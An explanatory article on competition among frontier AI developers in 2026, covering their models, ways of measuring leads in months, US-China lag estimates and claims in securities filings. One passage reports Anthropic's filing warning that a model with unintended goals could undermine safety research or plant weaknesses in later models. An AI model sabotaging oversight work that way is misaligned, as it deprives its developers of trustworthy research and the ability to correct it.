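# Competition among frontier AI developers: leads of weeks or months, national leadership and access to compute

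## The developers and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 there were about ten, half of them American and half Chinese. Their main products are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, code and images to answer questions, write software and carry out long office or research tasks. Most of the companies release a new model every few months, and their ranking changes nearly as often. Investors, officials and the companies themselves call this a race, and they usually state one developer's or country's lead over another in weeks or months.

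### The companies and their models

The American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta (which owns Facebook) and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI began as xAI, a startup that Elon Musk founded and later folded into his rocket company (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). In China, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai specialise in AI, while Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger groups with other businesses. Alibaba also runs online shopping and cloud computing services, and ByteDance runs TikTok and other apps.

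| Developer | Country | Flagship model, early December 2026 | First offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | October 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | United States | Grok 4.7 | September 2026 |
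| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash | April (as a preview) and September 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | by September 2026 |
| ByteDance | China | Seed 2.1 Pro | June 2026 |

DeepSeek has two entries because its newer model is the smaller one. The company claims that V4.1-Flash nevertheless beats some rivals' flagships (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). The release list on DeepSeek's documentation site, which the company keeps up to date, shows a revised version from October (DeepSeek, 2025). Google added a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). ByteDance launched Seed 2.1 in June (杨, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, 2026).

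In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared the publicly available models on a common scale on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 came first overall, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models that anyone can download. The best downloadable American model was Ergo, from Amazon, a company missing from the table above. The group of developers has no clear boundary, and a list drawn up next spring may well differ.

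Developers launch nearly every new model with a chart showing it ahead of a competitor's. These charts are sellers' claims, whichever country the seller is in. Alibaba claimed that Qwen4-Max outperformed both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). SpaceX showed Grok 4.7 ahead of two competitors on cost per task, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought.

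Outside tests are better evidence, though they can disagree. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro above every rival except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Two weeks later the same model ranked thirteenth on Agent Arena, which uses signs such as users' praise, complaints and corrections from more than 17,500 real working sessions. Both results can be right, since a model may do very well on set tasks and less well in real work with users.

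### How a company makes and sells a model

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them. During training, computers set these numbers by repeatedly running through the training material, comparing the model's output with what it should have been, and adjusting the weights a little. The first phase produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little skill at finishing a job, so later phases train that skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results.

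SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes these steps in unusually concrete terms. The company gave the model a longer supplementary training run than its predecessor's, partly on text generated by other models. It then used the older Grok 4.5 to produce new worked examples, removed the faulty ones with automatic checks, and moved on to reinforcement learning. So a developer's existing model also helps it build the next one.

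Developers often reuse a base model across several releases, so the time between releases is a poor guide to the effort behind them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, with some design changes and a large new round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Google moved more slowly toward Gemini 4. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the next generation would need much larger base models (9to5Google, 2026), and Google meanwhile went a long time without a new top model.

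Developers do a good deal of research around each big training run. Engineers train smaller trial models to find out which data, designs and methods to use at full scale, and many of these experiments turn up nothing worth using.

Once the model works, the company has to run it for customers, which engineers call inference. Each question a user sends occupies chips for a moment, and a long task can occupy them for hours. Consumers mostly use an app, free or by subscription. Businesses and programmers usually connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Grok 4.7 costs from $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek charges far less for its smaller V4.1-Flash. According to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M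 off-peak cached-input rate*, a million output tokens cost $0.60 at quiet times of day and double that at busy ones. Electricity companies also charge more at busy times, for a similar reason, since capacity is limited and demand rises and falls.

Developers use the same compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for training, experiments and inference, so a chip running a model for customers cannot train the next one at the same time. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because demand for Kimi K3 had brought it close to the limit of its compute, according to a headline carried by DoNews' *字节跳动发布Seed Audio 1.0音频创作模型* (2026). Google also has to divide the AI chips it designs between its own use and outside customers. Asked how he did this, Pichai answered that the first priority was what Google itself needed "to compete at the frontier".

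A company can avoid the choice for a while by buying more compute, but the money has to come from customers or from investors, who watch customer demand. In the spring of 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* cited a press report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if its revenue did not grow faster. Revenue from a popular model therefore helps to pay for its successor, but serving that model uses chips that could be used to develop the successor.

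### Release and open weights

Release means giving people outside the company access to a model, and it seldom happens all at once. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Everyone else got access on 13 October, the day Google announced the model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. These gaps of 12 or 13 days matter when people count leads in weeks. A company may also have a better model that it has shown to nobody, as Raschka warned in his own comparison.

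An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer gives up control in exchange for wide use. Other firms can adapt the model or sell access to it, within the terms of the licence, and the developer cannot recall copies. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence, which appears on the download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

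A model of this size is easier to download than to run. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard number format and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. No home computer with a single consumer graphics card can run a model that large. In practice, companies, universities and governments that already have a lot of compute can use the open weights directly, and ordinary users reach the model through them.

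The common division of the field into closed American models and open Chinese ones is becoming less accurate, though it was a fair rule of thumb for some time. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, although it had published those of earlier flagships. Amazon, meanwhile, published the weights of Ergo.

### Two contests

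Talk of "the AI race" conflates a contest between companies with one between countries. The two contests involve many of the same participants and much of the same hardware, but the prizes are different.

The companies compete for customers, capital, staff and chips. Success with one helps with the others, because revenue attracts investors, investment buys chips, and good researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips. Developers recruit from one another, sometimes with pay packages worth millions of dollars. Leads in this competition have been short-lived. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, Google then became the company to beat, and by the following spring Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers. Anthropic had aimed for an annual revenue rate of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and reached it eight months early. OpenAI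 had missed its own targets for revenue and users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cited.

More than one developer may be able to win this contest. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI was more worried about a single dominant laboratory than about backing the wrong one. Someone with shares in both would be expected to prefer that neither dominates, but customers' reluctance to commit to one model also suggests that there is room for several developers. For a developer, winning may therefore mean earning enough from one model to pay for the next and staying close enough to the front that customers keep coming back.

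The contest between countries is mainly between the United States and China, though Britain, India, Russia, South Korea and others also have AI strategies. Governments and armed forces are the competitors, and the developers supply them. They compete for economic gains, through higher productivity at home and a large share of sales abroad. They also compete for military advantage, by getting better intelligence, cyber operations and weapons than an adversary has, or getting the same ones sooner.

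Officials take an interest in AI products meant for office work partly because the same models can be used in cyber operations. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, according to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Governments also have powers that companies lack, such as export controls, which limit selling or giving access to chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. The United States uses them to restrict China's supply of advanced chips. China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither country has defined what winning would mean, and it is hard to define.

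The lead can pass from one company to another with little effect on the contest between countries. When first place passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic, shareholders had good reason to care, but the position of the United States against China hardly changed. Chinese developers also compete with one another. AsiaOne's *Alibaba unveils its most capable AI model to date* (2026) described fierce competition among Chinese technology companies and compared Alibaba's August model with Moonshot's, and DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash as better than Moonshot's and Z.ai's models. Company and national interests can also conflict. An American chip maker, for example, loses sales under export controls that its government believes will strengthen the country.

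The distinction between commercial and national competition matters most when a developer cites the national contest as its reason for moving fast. The rival most likely to take its customers next month may be another company in San Francisco. If an American developer paused and its customers went to another American developer, the company would lose heavily, but the country might lose very little. A company's statement about the race is good evidence of the position it has taken, but whether the statement is true has to be checked separately. This applies to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to Alibaba.

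### What critics fear

Critics worry about race dynamics, in which each developer moves faster because its rivals might. They fear that developers will do less safety work, because testing models for dangerous abilities and making them behave as intended take staff and compute that could go into the next model. They also fear that developers will cut short the last weeks of testing to release before a competitor. Both pressures grow when a lead is so short that a month's delay could lose it. This reasoning is plausible, but developers also have reasons to be careful, since a business customer may drop a supplier whose model fails badly. Google, though well behind its rivals, still held Gemini 4 Argon back from the public for two weeks after its first partners had it. There is not yet enough evidence to settle whether racing reduces investment in safety and speeds up releases, or whether a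 leader could slow down alone or, as some in the industry have urged, only together with its rivals.

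## What a lead of weeks or months means and how it is measured

In November 2026, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was four months or eight days, depending on how it was counted. With a four-month lead over its nearest rival, a developer can spend an extra month on testing and stay ahead, which it can't do with a lead of eight days.

### From points to months

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another. People observe scores on a set of tests, so they first measure a lead in points and then convert the points into time. If L(t) is the leader's best score at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the gap in score is L(t) − F(t). The gap in time can be measured backward or forward from t.

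The backward lag, b, is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now:

L(t − b) = F(t)

The forward lag, f, is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now:

F(t + f) = L(t)

If both scores rise at a steady rate, each lag is a simple division:

backward lag = gap in score ÷ leader's speed

forward lag = gap in score ÷ follower's speed

Suppose the gap is 7 points and the leader gains 14 points a year. The backward lag is six months. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, the forward lag is six months too. But a follower that gains only 7 points a year will need twelve months to reach the leader's current level, while one that gains 21 will need four. The faster follower will still be behind after those four months because the leader will also have improved. It closes the gap by 7 points a year, so it draws level after a full year.

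A backward lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and anyone can calculate it from a list of scores and release dates. A forward lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast or hindsight. Most published figures are backward lags, though readers tend to take them as forecasts ("China will have this in seven months"). The forecast holds only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

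### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These formulas require a scale that works for models from different years. Single benchmarks do not last long enough, because they saturate: once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one number. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different tests. Models are also tested on different benchmarks, but the sets overlap. If models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, B's two results show which benchmark was harder, so A and C can be placed on the same scale.

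In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C (its index score), the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope a, which sets how fast results improve as capability passes difficulty:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise should take the model only from 39% to 59%. The steeper test distinguishes better between models near its difficulty, but it also stops distinguishing between stronger models sooner. For models at 169 and 174, the formula predicts ARC-AGI scores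 of 99.3% and 99.8%, so a 5-point gap on the index changes the score by only about half a percentage point, compared with about 24 in the middle of the curve.

Epoch's program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together to best fit the whole table of results. It gives each model a range as well as a score. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only the differences between scores are therefore meaningful.

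Even the differences between scores can change, because new results also alter the fit for old models. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its scores of 1 September 2026 those two models are 2.9 points apart. A more basic objection is that models are good at different things. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a single number for capability as "over-simplified", and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, splits the number into four skills.

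Converting a lead from points to months also requires knowing how fast scores rise. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models not trained to do this, the rate was 6 points a year.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. The first American model to score at least as much was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6, on 5 March, so the backward lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months. The best American model in July, Claude Fable 5, was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, which is also 4.4 months at the trend rate of 14 points a year.

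The figure is less certain than the agreement suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exact, a score at the top of that range would put the model less than three months behind, and a score at the bottom would put it about seven months behind.

### Anthropic's 5 points in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch's newsletter gave it a score of 174 two days later. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At a rate of 14 points a year, the 5-point gap equals about 4.3 months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

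OpenAI caught up in less than 4.3 months. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index. Measured by public models, OpenAI's forward lag on 9 November was therefore at most eight days. Its backward lag was zero, because Anthropic had not offered the public a model as good as GPT-6 Astra before 9 November.

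Anthropic's lead lasted about a week but was unusually large. Fable 5.2 improved on the record by as much as the whole field normally does in 4.3 months. This figure is a poor guide to how long a rival will take to respond, because the rival has been working all along and may have its own model nearly ready.

The 5-point gap is also uncertain. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The later revision to 169 equals 2.6 months of progress at the trend rate, more than half of the supposed lead. Fable 5.2's score of 174 does not prove that the frontier has sped up, either. Epoch's trend line, extended to 12 November, gives 168.0 with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the score is at the very top of the expected range.

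If the frontier did move twice as fast, at 28 points a year, the same 5-point lead would equal only 2.1 months. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have equaled ten months. When the rate of progress doubles, a leader can therefore keep the same lead in capability while its lead in months halves. A steady lead of four months means 4.7 points at the present rate and 9.3 points at double the rate, so a rival that stays four months behind may be falling further behind in capability.

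### The main estimates

Most figures in public debate concern the United States and China. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American laboratories lead by six to nine months, but he gave no method for the estimate.

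A more recent calculation, based on Epoch's September scores, covers the six Chinese models that each set a new Chinese record on the index between January and August 2026. Each was released between 4.4 and 7.8 months after the first American model with at least the same score, and the median lag was about five months. Kimi K3 had the shortest lag.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. This comparison partly overlaps with the national one because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months and 8 points behind closed ones since January. Raschka's comparison of 3 December, which uses scores from Artificial Analysis, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models and Amazon's Ergo about six months behind.

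In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the lag at four to seven months in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025.

Developers also estimate the lead themselves. In September 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered written questions from a US House of Representatives committee. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model had "temporarily" narrowed the American lead from 18 months to six.

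| Source | Date | Measure | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, for Anthropic | September 2025 | Anthropic's own tests | DeepSeek R1 and American models | 6, down from 18 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best Chinese and best American since 2023 | Average 7, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some of them non-public | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | About 8 |
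| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight and best closed since January | Average 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and earlier closed models | 4 to 7 |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | September 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Six Chinese record-setters and first American model at the same level | 4.4 to 7.8 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | Open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 |
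| Freedom Frequency (Wang) | November 2026 | Not stated | American and Chinese laboratories | 6 to 9 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro and best public closed models | About 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by half a year. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the benchmarks use nonpublic questions.

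The details suggest why the two answers differ. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and Opus 4.6 scored between 92% and 95%. On PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On non-public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%. The mathematics tests are close to saturation, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. A developer can also tune a model to well-known tests, or the training data can include the test questions. These scores alone cannot separate these causes. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, could also make a gap look small.

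CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the competition, but Epoch's index supports CAISI's result. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on that index on 24 April 2026, and the first American model to score at least that high was again GPT-5, eight and a half months earlier.

Small margins on saturated tests also lead to the opposite claim, that hardly any gap is left. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* repeats the conclusion of Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap has "effectively closed", and cites DeepSeek's figures for R1, such as 97.3% on a mathematics test where OpenAI's o1 got 96.4%. Near the top of a test's range, a one-point difference can reflect very little progress or several months of it. GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which has no ceiling. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task,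 so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

The length of a lag also depends on which ability is measured. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on AISI's set of 70 cybersecurity tasks, a backward lag of about four months. On Epoch's general index, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind.

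Companies change places in the same way. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index and in mathematics, but 3 points behind it in software engineering. Later in the autumn, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but called it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Raschka ranked Fable 5.2 first in a comparison a week later. The index may also not track usefulness very closely at this level. Hong gave six models, including both leaders, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

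Estimates of a follower's lag also differ depending on when they are taken. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, then drops suddenly. Since the leader also advances in jumps, the drop can be large. On 31 March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus set a Chinese record of 149.4 and was 7.8 months behind. A week later Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.9 and was only 4.6 months behind, because the extra 1.5 points took it past several OpenAI models from the previous autumn. Estimates therefore understate the follower's typical lag on release day and overstate it just before the next release. If the follower releases a better model every three months, its average lag is about six weeks longer than its lag on release days.

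The measured lag also depends on which model is chosen as the follower. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's index and was only five months behind. The two models' intervals overlap, so their ranking is uncertain, but the choice between them changes "China's lag" by more than three months.

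An average over several years also hides how the lag changes over time. Epoch's seven-month average includes 2024, when Chinese developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, still scored slightly below GPT-4, which was then almost 15 months old. No lag in the 2026 scores is that long.

Anthropic's figures for R1 are the hardest to reconcile with the other figures. On Epoch's September scores, the first American model to beat R1 was o1, which appeared 34 days earlier. That gap is much shorter than Clark's six months, and shorter than the minimum of four months that Epoch had found on an earlier version of its scores. Clark's starting point of 18 months is even harder to reconcile with Epoch's scores. By the same method, DeepSeek's V3, released a few weeks before R1, was about three and a half months behind, or seven and a half at the lower end of its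 interval.

Anthropic tested for abilities that matter to national security, so its results need not match a general index. But Clark did not explain how the company arrived at 18 months, and in the same document he urged Congress to tighten export controls. The word "temporarily" is also odd, because when Anthropic tested DeepSeek's revised R1 in the spring, it again found a lag of about six months in most areas. Anthropic's 18 months and the two months implied by DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks are both best read as statements of each company's position.

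### Public and internal leads

All the figures above, except perhaps Wang's, compare models that outsiders can use. A public lead is the gap between released models. An internal lead is the gap between the best models each developer has, released or not. The two differ whenever the developers wait for different lengths of time between finishing a model and releasing it:

internal lead = public lead + leader's waiting time − follower's waiting time

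Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released four months earlier. If the American company had held its model for three months before release and the Chinese company held its own for two weeks, the internal lead was six and a half months. If the Chinese company instead held its model for more than three months, the internal lead was less than four months.

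Developers do sometimes wait before releasing a model. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics for weeks before the public could use it, according to the newsletter post *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. On the day of release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In the weeks before release, OpenAI's position in every public ranking was based on an older model.

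In the middle of May 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had 155.9 points on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, a gap equal to five months of progress on the trend. Anthropic also had a model called Mythos, which was available only to selected users and has no score in Epoch's table. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that members of Congress were asking for more defenders to get access to it. On 9 June, 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took the record with 162.5 points. As in November, a gap equal to months of progress on the trend lasted only weeks.

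Counting unreleased models would probably lengthen the leaders' measured lead over open-weight models. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch considered its own four-month estimate likely to be too low, because closed developers have advanced models that they have not released. That is plausible, though Chinese companies can hold models back too. Nobody knows, for any two rivals, how long each held its models before release. Even a developer that believes it is ahead knows only about its own unreleased models and has to guess at its competitors' from what they release.

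## How the developers describe their own advantage

Developers vary how they describe their position to investors, customers, recruits and governments. Besides test scores, a company may cite its revenue, its chips, its weekly app users or its customers' trust as evidence that it is ahead. Most of these claims come from people with something to sell, but a company can face legal penalties for some of them if they are false.

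### Securities filings as evidence

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, usually as part of a registration statement called Form S-1. Buyers can sue if the document misstates an important fact or misleads by leaving one out. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, published its prospectus in May 2026 and listed in June. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI filed a confidential draft on 8 June and had not set a listing date by July, according to PitchBook (2026). Google, Meta and Alibaba have been listed for years, but they report on AI as part of much larger businesses, so it is harder to see what their models earn.

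The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful about the sales figures in its filing. It also encourages the company to mention every danger its lawyers can think of, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. A sentence in the "Risk Factors" chapter about losing to competitors is therefore weak evidence that the company expects to lose. The US regulator does not vouch for the contents either. Anthropic had to print on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at such length for shareholders and so little about the risks to everyone else.

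### Anthropic

Revenue is Anthropic's best-documented strength. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sales rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Sales reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under long contracts, and on charges for matching donations.

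Anthropic also names automated AI research, the use of AI models to build better ones, as an advantage. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic wrote for the general public, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure measures only the amount of code, and research could speed up by much less. Anthropic described the same development to investors as a danger. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with unintended goals could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Nolan (2026) quotes the warning in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

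Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets automated research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. On 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Eight days later, it reported that it had reached the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so its advantage is partly a forecast.

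Trust is harder to quantify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, in the hope that those companies will copy it. That would end Anthropic's advantage. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz found little of this in the prospectus, where he thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety.

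A developer can also lose customers because of its principles. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

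### OpenAI

OpenAI bases its case to investors on its size. In March 2026 it gave them a document resembling a prospectus, which CNBC saw. According to *OpenAI's IPO century*, a summary by the investor site Bulios, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $665 billion on compute through 2030. That revenue is only about $15 a year per weekly user, so OpenAI's lead in revenue is much smaller than its lead in users.

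In the same document, OpenAI put Microsoft first in its list of risks. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and holds 27% of its for-profit business, but it also sells its own AI. Anthropic has a similar problem with Google, which helped it grow but also sells its own AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less secure when he spoke to his staff. Vested Finance's *OpenAI Is Going Public. But Here's the Complicated Part* reports that in December 2025 he declared a "code red" and told them to improve ChatGPT before working on newer projects such as a wearable device and an advertising platform. Vested Finance is an investment blog, but its account fits press reports the following spring that OpenAI had missed targets for users and revenue. The two messages are compatible, because a company can have by far the largest audience and still worry that people will leave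 if another chatbot is better.

When OpenAI launches a model, it talks about what the model can do, as it did with the open mathematical problems that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve. Its public comments on its finances are brief. It told Fortune (2026) in June that a stock market listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were likely to be easier as a private company. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders will learn about its finances mostly from leaks.

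### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's strongest claim is that it can build data centres cheaply. In an early draft of its prospectus, SpaceX put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the company later deleted the figure. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under a contract that runs until May 2029, and Morningstar calculated that this rent would repay the cost of the clusters in less than a month.

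The low figure can hardly be the full cost. SpaceX's capital spending on AI in the first quarter of 2026 alone was $7.7 billion, equal to six months of Anthropic's rent, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The low figure probably leaves out the chips, the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

SpaceXAI looks much weaker as a seller of models. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the AI unit, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million and lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter. One month of rent from Anthropic is more than that quarter's revenue. SpaceXAI earns a great deal from its compute, but the chips it rents to Anthropic, a direct competitor, are not used to train Grok.

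Elon Musk is more confident in public than his company is in its filings. While he was promoting data centres in orbit, SpaceX warned investors that the project was at an early stage, depended on unproven technologies and might never make money. Since the first Grok in 2023, the company has also named its access to posts on X as an advantage. Outsiders can't easily value proprietary data like this, because only the owner can test how much it improves a model.

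### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google usually says its strength is that it owns every layer of the business. It has a research laboratory, designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and can put a model into products that billions of people already use. Axios described the company's "cash moat", and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's lead over its rivals "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise another $80 billion for AI.

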